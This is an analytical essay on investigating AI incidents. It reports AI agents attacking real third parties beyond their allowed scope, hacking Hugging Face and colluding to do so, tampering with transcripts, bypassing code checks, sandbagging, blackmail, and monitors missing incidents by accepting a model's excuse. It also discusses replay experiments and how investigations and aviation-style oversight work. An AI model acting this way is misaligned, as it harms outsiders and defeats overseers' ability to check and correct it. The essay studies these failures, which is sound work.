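A large gain marks a piece that pushed the model towards the action. The researchers then remove single sentences from that piece to see which mattered. In one example, a customer asked about a delayed parcel and the agent simply issued a refund. The method traced this to a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high scores. Qian and colleagues tried the method with one model on only eight cases, all of which they had constructed. The gain also depends on what came earlier, so a piece that repeats an earlier temptation may show little gain. Similarly, a flaw's share of the blame can depend on the order in which one adds the flaws.

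What investigators learn depends on what they change.

| What they change | Example | What a fall in harmful acts would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Add a clear statement of which systems are off limits | Missing instructions contributed |
| Belief | Add evidence that the target is real | The model had acted on a false belief |
| Model | Let another model continue from the same point | Something particular to the first model contributed |

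A developer has reason to hope for one of the first two results, because they make its model look sounder than the third does.

### What stopped Mythos 5, and what did not

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) applied these tests to the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The company had at first explained that the model believed its targets were simulated. If that belief drove its actions, evidence that the targets were real should have stopped it.

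Anthropic first checked whether the model could recognise such evidence. It took the replies that the original had received from outside systems and showed them to separate copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the original had treated the replies as real for about 1% of its actions and as simulated for 72%, and had not considered whether they were real for the other 27%.

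The gap probably overstates the bias. Anthropic had asked the copies whether each reply was real, but nobody had asked the original. The copies also hadn't read the instructions, which said there was no internet access, so they lacked the original's reason to expect a simulation.

That reason should have weakened as the replies came in, however. Suppose the instructions made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each reply was twice as likely if the internet was real as if it was simulated. Seven independent replies would then make the real internet more likely, because 2⁷ is 128. The replies were not independent, since one very good replica could have produced them all, but Mythos 5 received far more than seven.

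Anthropic then returned the model to the moment when it was about to commit to the upload and added technical signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. At an earlier point, when the model was still exploring, adding such signs also made no significant difference to what it did.

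A direct statement that the host was live on the public internet had much more effect. When the latest reply included one, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. The model therefore dropped its original plan when it was certain the target was real, but not when it only strongly suspected so. If it had made an innocent mistake, it should have become more careful as its doubts grew.

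The context also mattered. Because Anthropic's original instructions had not said which systems were off limits, the researchers added a reminder near the harmful acts, but its effect faded quickly.

| Model's turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", meaning that the model continues partly because it has already been continuing. The missing limits were therefore a contributing cause, and Anthropic was responsible for them. But the experiment doesn't show that a sentence in the original instructions would have prevented the upload. The model would have read that sentence before building up any momentum, but it would then have taken more than a thousand actions before the package went online.

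### Different causes in the other incidents

In its July account, Anthropic cited as a point in its own favour that its newest model, an internal research model, had stopped when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of runs.

The stop was unusual, but it did depend on the evidence. The model never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always backed off when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real.

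A rate of 5.5% doesn't mean that the attack would have gone on indefinitely. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, the chance that it would stop within 200 actions would be

1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 68%

If the model's decisions were closely linked, for example because it kept returning to the same interpretation, it might never have stopped. Anthropic says it does not know how closely the decisions were linked.

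The same model's incident had another cause that Anthropic could have removed. The test system had automatically shut down the model's assigned target, so the model could no longer do the task. In replays where Anthropic told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of finding the target gone.

Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It knew the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it. In replays, it engaged with the company's systems in some way about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record for a long-established business barely changed the rate (67%). A banner on the company's system saying access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and most of that was reading pages and data. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. This model's behavior depended on permission rather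 than realism, so "it thought the target was simulated" would have been the wrong explanation.

### Another model in the same place

Anthropic also let other Claude models take over just before the harmful acts. The figures below, some of them approximate, show how often each model declined to go ahead on its next turn.

| Model that continued | Mythos 5's incident | Research model's incident | Opus 4.7's incident |
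|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

In the first incident, changing the model and adding a fresh reminder each stopped most of the harmful behaviour. Both the model and the missing limits therefore contributed to it, and the reductions from the two changes add up to more than 100%. In the research model's incident, Opus 5 did no better than the original model, so it would be wrong to claim generally that newer models have solved the problem.

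The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original models, because Anthropic picked moments when the original model had gone ahead with the action. To balance this, Anthropic could find moments when Opus 5 misbehaved and replay them with Mythos 5. The substitute models may also have been less likely to continue a plan because another model had written it.

Anthropic therefore also built complete simulated exercises that each model went through from the start. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour, so the differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves.

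### The UK institute's replays

In August, AISI did not yet know when Mythos 5 had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to find out by replaying the attempt to get malicious code past the maintainer of a public software project. They edited the summary that a model receives when its earlier record grows too long to keep. They inserted up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the exercise and that the attack would affect real people. Mythos 5 then had up to 50 turns to continue.

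After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. It mostly stopped only when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, though it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing a harmful act as continuing, so not every run ended in an attempt.

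This result may differ from Anthropic's finding that a single blunt line was enough because Anthropic put its line in the most recent reply, while AISI put its clarifications in a long summary that the model's own activity soon pushed further back in the context. AISI's edited summary also still listed the attack among the next steps, which contradicted the clarifications. Opus 5.5 received the same kind of summary and never attacked, which suggests that the contradiction was not the whole cause, although that model also showed more awareness that it might be in a test.

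Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what the models said and what they did was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Both teams also found that Mythos 5's answers became more convenient as it went on. In Anthropic's incident, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in as many as 88% of its answers shortly after it committed to the upload, but in almost none by the time it published the package. In AISI's replays, the longer its attack lasted, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated.

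To see how widespread the problem was, AISI ran 100 simulated scenarios in which models could attack a third party to complete a hacking exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The figures for the two newer Claude models are far below the 31% and 33% in Anthropic's simulations. Anthropic used different scenarios and counted a wider range of harmful acts, including faking an identity. Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than the two newer models in both sets of tests, but neither set of percentages should be treated as a model's general rate of misbehavior.

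A low rate of attempted attacks doesn't always reflect restraint. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but according to its reasoning, this was mainly because of practical obstacles. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

### Testing for misalignment or a mistake

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses the term "model forensics" for investigating why a model did something harmful. Investigators read many transcripts, form rival explanations, and use each one to predict what would happen if they changed the situation. They aim to show whether misalignment or a mistake caused the act.

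The essay illustrates this with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A user asked it to add an automatic check for a type of programming error and then save its work. The code already contained many such errors, so the check blocked the save. The model was supposed to fix them all, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the check instead. In its reasoning, it remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

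The investigators first asked whether the model was avoiding the work on purpose. If so, it should have taken fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, then when asked about the same situation from the outside, it should sometimes have said that the errors didn't need fixing, but it never did.

They then tested whether the model knew that the user would disapprove of its shortcuts. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting a model that knew this to pick a narrow review more often after taking a shortcut. It didn't, and they concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

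This conclusion depends heavily on the second test. A person can knowingly skip part of a job without hiding it. By the essay's definition, a model is misaligned if it knew the user wanted something else, so the absence of a cover-up can't rule out misalignment. The essay says that the model may have suspected a test or misunderstood the choice, and that this conclusion could easily be wrong.

### Whether benign findings depend on who is looking

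The essay describes ten cases of alarming behaviour with a benign explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 replaced defamatory material about Anthropic with made-up search results, apparently because it thought the material was an attempt to manipulate it. In another, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test after reading that a high score would affect its release, because it often took this as an instruction to do badly. In a third, removing one instruction about pursuing its own goals reduced Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%.

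Some of these explanations came from people with a stake in them. AISI found that Claude models sometimes refused to help with safety research, and Anthropic, their developer, later suggested that the models may have mistaken similar requests for attempts to trick them. But the essay's team supplied the DeepSeek case and a second Kimi case, and had no obvious reason to protect either company. The essay also says that forensics would be especially useful for proving real misalignment. The developer's interest therefore can't account for all ten.

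The choice of label may matter more. One of the ten is Claude Mythos Preview's overly aggressive way of completing tasks, which the essay attributes to an excessive drive to achieve the user's goals. In September, Anthropic cited reckless acts by the same model as an earlier example of misalignment. Such behaviour counts as benign if the test is whether the model had hidden goals of its own, but not if the test is whether it accepted a risk that people would have rejected.

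Investigators can also read the same experimental result in two ways. When clearer instructions stopped models from disabling a shutdown mechanism, the essay took this as a sign that the models had been confused. Mythos 5 also abandoned its original route after a clear enough statement, but Anthropic called it concerning that nothing less clear had worked. The models' responses to weaker hints distinguish the two readings, because a confused model should change its behaviour as its beliefs change. Investigators who find that a clear instruction works should therefore try a few vague ones before they call the model confused.

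The second Kimi case presents a similar difficulty. The model had been copying known answers into its solution, but it stopped when the software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so. The essay attributes the copying to poor judgement. But the extra question may have made the model think more carefully, or it may have signalled that someone was checking. To separate the two, the investigators could instead ask for an equally long note on an unrelated subject, make it clear that someone would read the note, and see whether the copying still stopped.

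### What a replay leaves out

A model that says its surroundings are simulated during a replay is right. In 89% of AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so AISI left it out of the main incident replays. A model may attack more readily than it would in reality if it thinks nobody can get hurt, or less readily if it suspects that its good behaviour is being tested. Investigators can detect these suspicions only when the model mentions them.

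Most replays also start partway through the incident. AISI resumed its incident from a point where Mythos 5 had already begun to act against the maintainer, and the model may have continued largely because it had already started. A high rate of such actions from that point is good evidence about whether the model would stop, but poor evidence of how likely it was to act this way in the first place.

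Graders can make mistakes that nobody catches, because there are too many runs for people to read. The model's excuse can also mislead them. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which also relied on a language model, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about half when it couldn't. AISI used Opus 5 to grade every model's output, including Opus 5's own. Comparisons between two versions of the same replay are more reliable than single rates, because most of a grader's errors should affect both versions.

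The chain of thought may not reflect what drove the model. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool picked up a signal that they were real. The tool's output can include fabrications, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. The model's answers to questions were unreliable too. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told its reply was a private note, and in 13% otherwise.

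### What a model should have noticed

Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 had "clear evidence" that it was on the real internet. But the investigators already knew this when they opened the transcript, and hindsight could affect their judgement of a model as much as their judgement of a nurse. They saw a genuine security certificate as proof that the model was online, but a model that had read that it was offline could have taken the certificate for another detail of an elaborate exercise.

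The model also had some reason to expect a simulation. Anthropic says that many of its training environments are simulations and that its models may therefore tend to assume they are in one when unsure. If so, Anthropic's training partly caused the false belief.

Replays can use judges who don't know how the incident ended. Copies of Mythos 5 that rated single replies without this knowledge still judged 79% to be signs of a real system. But Anthropic doesn't report how often they would say the same of replies from a good simulation. If they did so 70% of the time, a verdict of "real" would be almost no evidence (79/70 ≈ 1.1). If they did so 10% of the time, each such verdict would multiply the odds that the system was the real internet by about eight. Security experts could do the same exercise with a mixture of real and simulated records.

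Hindsight may also have affected AISI's work. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers knew this conclusion was wrong, which may have made them more likely to find fault with the reasoning, just as physicians in the study by Zwaan and colleagues found twice as many biases in a doctor's reasoning when the diagnosis seemed wrong. Some of the arguments are bad whether or not the maintainer was real. In one, a model treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although it was 2026. Others are more debatable, such as the argument that no proper exercise would depend on attacking a stranger. AISI calls this circular because it assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, but it isn't an absurd guess about how careful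 testers behave.

AISI checked one of its conclusions without relying on the model's account. It gave Opus 5 only the commands and replies from 25 replays and asked whether they linked the maintainer to the exercise. Opus 5 found evidence against a link in 18 replays, evidence for one in one replay, and no evidence either way in six. This suggests that Mythos 5 had no good reason to become more confident during those replays. But the replies came from a simulator, and the investigators had edited the record to make the maintainer's independence clearer, so the result doesn't show how strong the evidence was in July.

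Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 was reckless is less vulnerable to hindsight bias than its finding that the model's reasoning was biased. During the incident, Mythos 5 reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be acceptable. When investigators later replayed the incident from that point and asked how likely it was that the target was real, the model estimated 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1% or 2% and continued. A 5% chance of attacking strangers is reason enough to stop and check, and would have been even if the target had turned out to be a simulation.

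## Who investigates: the company, outside experts or a language model

Anthropic ran most of those replays on its own models, and it chose which moments to replay and which results to publish. It had the full transcripts, the models and the people who had trained them, but it also had the most to lose from the findings. Outside investigators usually have less at stake, but they have access to less evidence. Both companies and outside investigators now use language models for much of the reading because the models can read far more transcripts than people can, although the model doing the reading is sometimes one that may have contributed to the failure.

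### Six days at OpenAI

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the nonprofit METR, which tests advanced AI models, published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to establish what the models had done, how their reasoning had developed, whether they had deceived anyone, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Investigators would also examine whether particular training had taught the behaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

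OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation on July 29. Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, carried it out with two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. They had planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

| What METR had proposed | What the investigators got |
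|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents, but access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was behind the rest |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data, to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |

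OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and that even its own researchers could not use it. That may be a sensible precaution with a model that has attacked another company, but it meant the investigators could not replay the incident with that model, the way Anthropic and AISI did with Mythos 5. The investigators instead had to infer why the model acted as it did from what it had written.

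OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six were about what had happened: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was the only one explicitly about a cause. It concerned whether the nature of the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

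None of the seven questions covered what OpenAI's staff had known or decided. The agreement also excluded the quality of the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The period in scope began on June 26, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. OpenAI had listed its weak response to warning signs since May among the causes of the break-in, but that response fell outside either the dates or the questions. A list of agreed questions affects what investigators find, just as the categories in an accident manual do. With this list, the three could find causes in the model, its instructions or the test, but hardly in a manager's decision.

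### What the outsiders added

OpenAI first wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. The outside investigators found a different motive. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. The test's developers estimated that this was true of roughly 30% to 40% of targets.

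Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they believed an automated scorer would also check how they got each answer and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

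A developer could respond by guarding the answers better if the models were trying to get them, but that would do little if the models were trying to fool the scorer. In that case, the developer would have to examine how its training rewards a passing score and why it gives models impossible tasks.

The agents were mistaken about the scorer, but this doesn't make the attack a mistake under the definition Shah and colleagues use. The investigators found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the others on the board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

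On the seventh question, the investigators concluded that the test had contributed, because an impossible task leads an agent to look widely for ways to cheat. One researcher also told them that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the agents accepted assignments from one another. The investigators could not look into this because training was outside their scope.

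The repeated visits also improved the evidence. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts picked by searching for signs of the break-in. That sample couldn't show what agents did if they stayed out of the attack. After the investigators raised the problem, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators used the larger set to correct some of their own errors. For example, they had thought a recurring name referred to a stage in a project, but it belonged to an agent that was handing out work to hundreds of others.

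They also checked whether the transcripts were complete by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the messages, but a company that wanted to hide some transcripts would have had to remove the matching messages too.

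OpenAI drew on the outsiders' work when it wrote its own August report, so matching findings in the two reports are not independent confirmation. The outsiders had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's report showed "a distinct lack of self-reflection", especially about decision-making and safety culture. He was far more struck by the outside report. But the outsiders couldn't supply the missing reflection, because their agreement excluded decision-making and safety culture.

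### Whether this was independence

Critics objected that OpenAI had set the dates, could remove any non-public information from the text, and could choose not to invite anyone next time. Some argued that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent. One said the investigators should have withdrawn when they couldn't see the transcripts from the time the agents began to coordinate.

The investigators conceded part of this in a footnote, writing that they had been "consciously aware" that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. After OpenAI commented on the draft, the investigators corrected it and also changed its structure, emphasis and tone. Even a change in emphasis can affect where readers put the blame.

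They nevertheless stood by their conclusions and told readers a good deal about what was missing. They had agreed with OpenAI at the outset that they could describe the terms of the inquiry. OpenAI limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, where their private version had more than 100, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. They stated at the top of the report that, apart from what they noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

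Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify, so outsiders should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would then not have to trust the investigators' judgement, and could tell a demanding investigator from a friendly one. She thinks the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this, and tells careful readers that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine".

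Readers can't fully check the investigators' results, because the investigators did not publish the instructions they gave the models that sorted the transcripts. Those instructions can change a result a lot. The investigators reported that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%. Without the instructions, a reader can't judge which figure is fairer. Published evidence also can't make up for a narrow scope. The answers to the seven questions don't cover the decision to restart testing on July 7.

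The investigators' dependence on the company for access is probably a stronger reason to doubt them than money. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and the free use of OpenAI's models was worth about 0.6% of that, so it could have paid for them itself. But it can't buy internal transcripts, which only the company can provide. Even a well-funded investigator who depends on that access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

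### METR's work at Anthropic

In September Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four hacking incidents. The terms were broader than OpenAI's. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it.

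METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Its list of updates, which runs to November 5, contains no report on these incidents. But the list also omits the Hugging Face report, which METR did publish, so the absence is weak evidence. An extension or a late start could explain any delay.

Other reviews at Anthropic show how much the terms can vary even between the same two organisations. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal risk report, under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Neither was an incident review, but a company could apply the same terms to one.

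| Subject of METR's review | What METR could see | What the company could do to the text | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident | About 1,300 transcripts, plus conversations with staff | Redact non-public information | Some details, with a note where they mattered |
| A section of Anthropic's August risk report | The risk report alone | Redact anything or veto publication | Nothing |
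| AI's effect on Anthropic's research | Extensive internal information | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The company with the most power over the text removed nothing, while the review with high access lost most of its best evidence. This is unsurprising, because reviewers with deep access come across more secrets than those who have seen only a company's own report. Anthropic said it had made the redactions in November to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers had to trust METR's judgement, which is what Cotra wants to avoid.

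Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise and should be independent, meaning that they should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. He says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. Gyges compares this with accounting, where auditors who had lived with or dated the people they audit would generally have to step aside.

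His point about access is the strongest. An evaluator who can see nothing without the company's permission arguably depends on it operationally, and so would fail Anthropic's own test. The social ties are harder to avoid, because few people can analyse an advanced model's behaviour and most of them have worked with or near the companies that build such models. An investigator chosen for having no connections might also not notice when an engineer's explanation makes no sense. METR at least discloses its ties, so readers can take them into account.

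### How aviation separates the jobs

Air accident investigators don't need an invitation to investigate. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international treaty on civil aviation, the country where a plane crashes is responsible for an investigation, whose only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States this is the job of the NTSB, which also investigated the Uber crash. In the 1970s Congress separated the NTSB completely from the Department of Transportation, which includes the aviation regulator, because an investigator may have to criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. The NTSB can subpoena evidence. American law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so a company has less to fear from helping it find the cause.

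The manufacturer still takes part because it knows the aircraft best. The NTSB brings in engineers from the manufacturer and the airline, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers and writes the analysis itself. It can also penalize a company that tries to publicize its own explanation first. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight. That June, during the investigation, Boeing gave reporters non-public details and its own view of the causes. In response, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information the investigation produced.

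OpenAI did almost the reverse. It ran the main investigation, invited outsiders to look at part of it, and kept the right to remove information from what they wrote.

Investigators who are independent of the manufacturer and the regulator can still have a stake in the findings. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Investigators from the Ethiopian government, which owns the airline, led the inquiry. Investigators from the American NTSB took part because Boeing had built the plane. Both sides agreed that the flight control software had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after a sensor gave false readings. The Ethiopian investigators blamed the sensor's failure on electrical faults that dated from the plane's production. The NTSB thought instead that something had struck the sensor, most likely a bird. It also said that the Ethiopian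 report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

Each government therefore favoured the explanation under which its own country's company was less to blame. That doesn't show that either was wrong, and a bird strike leaves physical traces that experts can examine. Aviation rules also provide a safeguard that AI lacks by letting participating countries have their objections attached to the final report, so readers can find the dispute in one place.

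A developer could do some of this now, by letting outside investigators set their own questions and printing their dissent in its postmortem, but subpoena power requires a law. AI failures can also stay hidden inside a company, while a plane crash is usually public at once. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the attack. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, an outside investigator might never have heard of the attack.

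### What the law makes a company say about causes

Reporting laws make companies disclose serious incidents, but most require little about why they happened. Under California's SB 53, a developer's report to the state's emergency services office must give the date, the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but the report doesn't have to name a cause.

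The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Self-serving explanations are often sincere, so much of the self-serving bias that psychologists have found in people would be legal in a company.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cuts the deadline to 72 hours and also requires only a short account. Illinois's SB 315 will instead require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor might discover that a company had described an incident misleadingly, but perhaps a year later, when some logs may be gone.

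European rules call for more, including an investigation by the provider for high-risk systems and a root cause analysis from companies that have signed the code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model for the evaluation. These powers come closest to the NTSB's, but the AI Office doesn't have to use them. Under both American and European law, the company still gives the first account of what went wrong, and usually nobody has a duty to check it.

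### Why investigators now depend on language models

Even an investigator with full legal powers would struggle to read all the evidence. The three investigators had six days, and most of the Hugging Face transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If the average were only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one transcript would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 of them would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 years of full-time work for one person.

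The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large groups of copies of itself. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for anyone to check fully. One copy left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for altered transcripts found 96 but missed the tampering by the agent that had started the main message board.

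These errors could favour anyone, but Sol was also often biased towards the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to a private project, with a description that made the code look innocent. The copy of Sol that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive.

The investigators asked a second copy of the model to review the episode. Its review suggested that the first copy had perhaps made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the agent had got approval from the other agents on the message board. A review by the same model is a poor check because both copies are likely to share blind spots.

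Sol was also under investigation, as it accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they wrote that they were not confident they would have noticed. Using another company's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to show confidential transcripts to a competitor. Running a model with published weights on OpenAI's own computers might have avoided that disclosure, although the model would probably have been less capable.

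Anthropic faced a similar problem when it searched for other incidents like its own. Its first search, which also relied on an AI agent, covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the set containing the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

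That result is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. A reviewer that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four known ones with a probability of

0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

A fairly poor reviewer could have found these four incidents again, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search. To measure how much Claude misses, Anthropic could hide made-up incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and count how many Claude finds.

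Anthropic found in tests that new monitors, which read a model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness, would have caught every incident except the most serious one. They missed that one because they accepted Mythos 5's excuse.

### Whether a model favours its own kind

Sol's leniency has at least two possible explanations. It may have favored agents like itself, as a company's engineers might favor their own product. Or it may accept whatever account it has just read, in which case it would be equally lenient toward a rival company's agents. The investigators can't tell from their experience which explanation is right, because all the agents they studied came from OpenAI.

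A simple experiment could test whether a language model judges failures more leniently when the agents involved were built on it. Two models, A and B, each score the severity of the same incidents from 0 to 10. Half the incidents involve agents built on A and half involve agents built on B, and the researchers remove every name. The scores below are invented.

| Judge | Average score for A's conduct | Average score for B's conduct |
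|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 6 |
| Model B | 5 | 7 |

Model A gives its own side a lower score than the other side, which looks like favouritism. But model B sees the same gap of two points, so A's agents probably did behave better. Model A is also a point kinder than B to everyone. The amount of favouritism is the difference between the two gaps:

(6 − 4) − (7 − 5) = 0

If A had given its own agents 3 instead of 4, the result would have been 1. Even then, the researchers could not say which model's scores were biased. A might have scored its own agents too high, or B might have scored its own too high and so made A's gap look large by comparison. To find out, they would need scores from human experts or from a third model with no agents in the sample. This matters for comparisons like AISI's, in which Opus 5 graded the conduct of every model, including itself.

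An impartial investigator can still get the cause of a failure wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues collected records of failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. Human experts marked which agent was responsible for each failure and at which step the decisive error occurred. The researchers then asked language models to identify both. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

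Models have become far more capable since then, so these figures are only a starting point for judging current ones. The gap between them still matters because a review that identifies the right agent but the wrong step doesn't show engineers what to repair, much as blaming the nurse without examining the shortened note wouldn't.

The step is also hard to find, even for a careful reader, because the log doesn't show what would have happened if an error had been corrected. Zhang and colleagues defined the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Investigators can test for it if the system is still available to replay. In a log with 200 steps, replaying the system 20 times from every step would take 4,000 runs. If a language model first picks the ten most suspicious steps, the investigators need only 200 runs, and they can add a few steps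 chosen at random to check whether the model picked the wrong ones.

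## What blameless reviews in software and root cause analysis in medicine achieve

Investigators can see every step an AI agent took by reading its transcript, but not why the staff on call let it continue. Only the staff can explain that, and they may leave things out if they could lose their jobs for answering honestly. Software companies and hospitals had this problem long before AI, and many now promise not to punish people for what a review finds. Researchers have since audited hundreds of hospital reviews and tallied their recommendations.

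### How a blameless review works

*Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a 2012 essay by the engineer John Allspaw on Kitchen Soap, explains why the online marketplace Etsy holds blameless reviews. Engineers involved in an incident describe what they did and when, what they saw, what they expected and what they had assumed. Allspaw argues that punishing them starts a cycle in which engineers stop giving details, managers lose touch with how people really do the work, faults stay hidden, and another failure becomes more likely.

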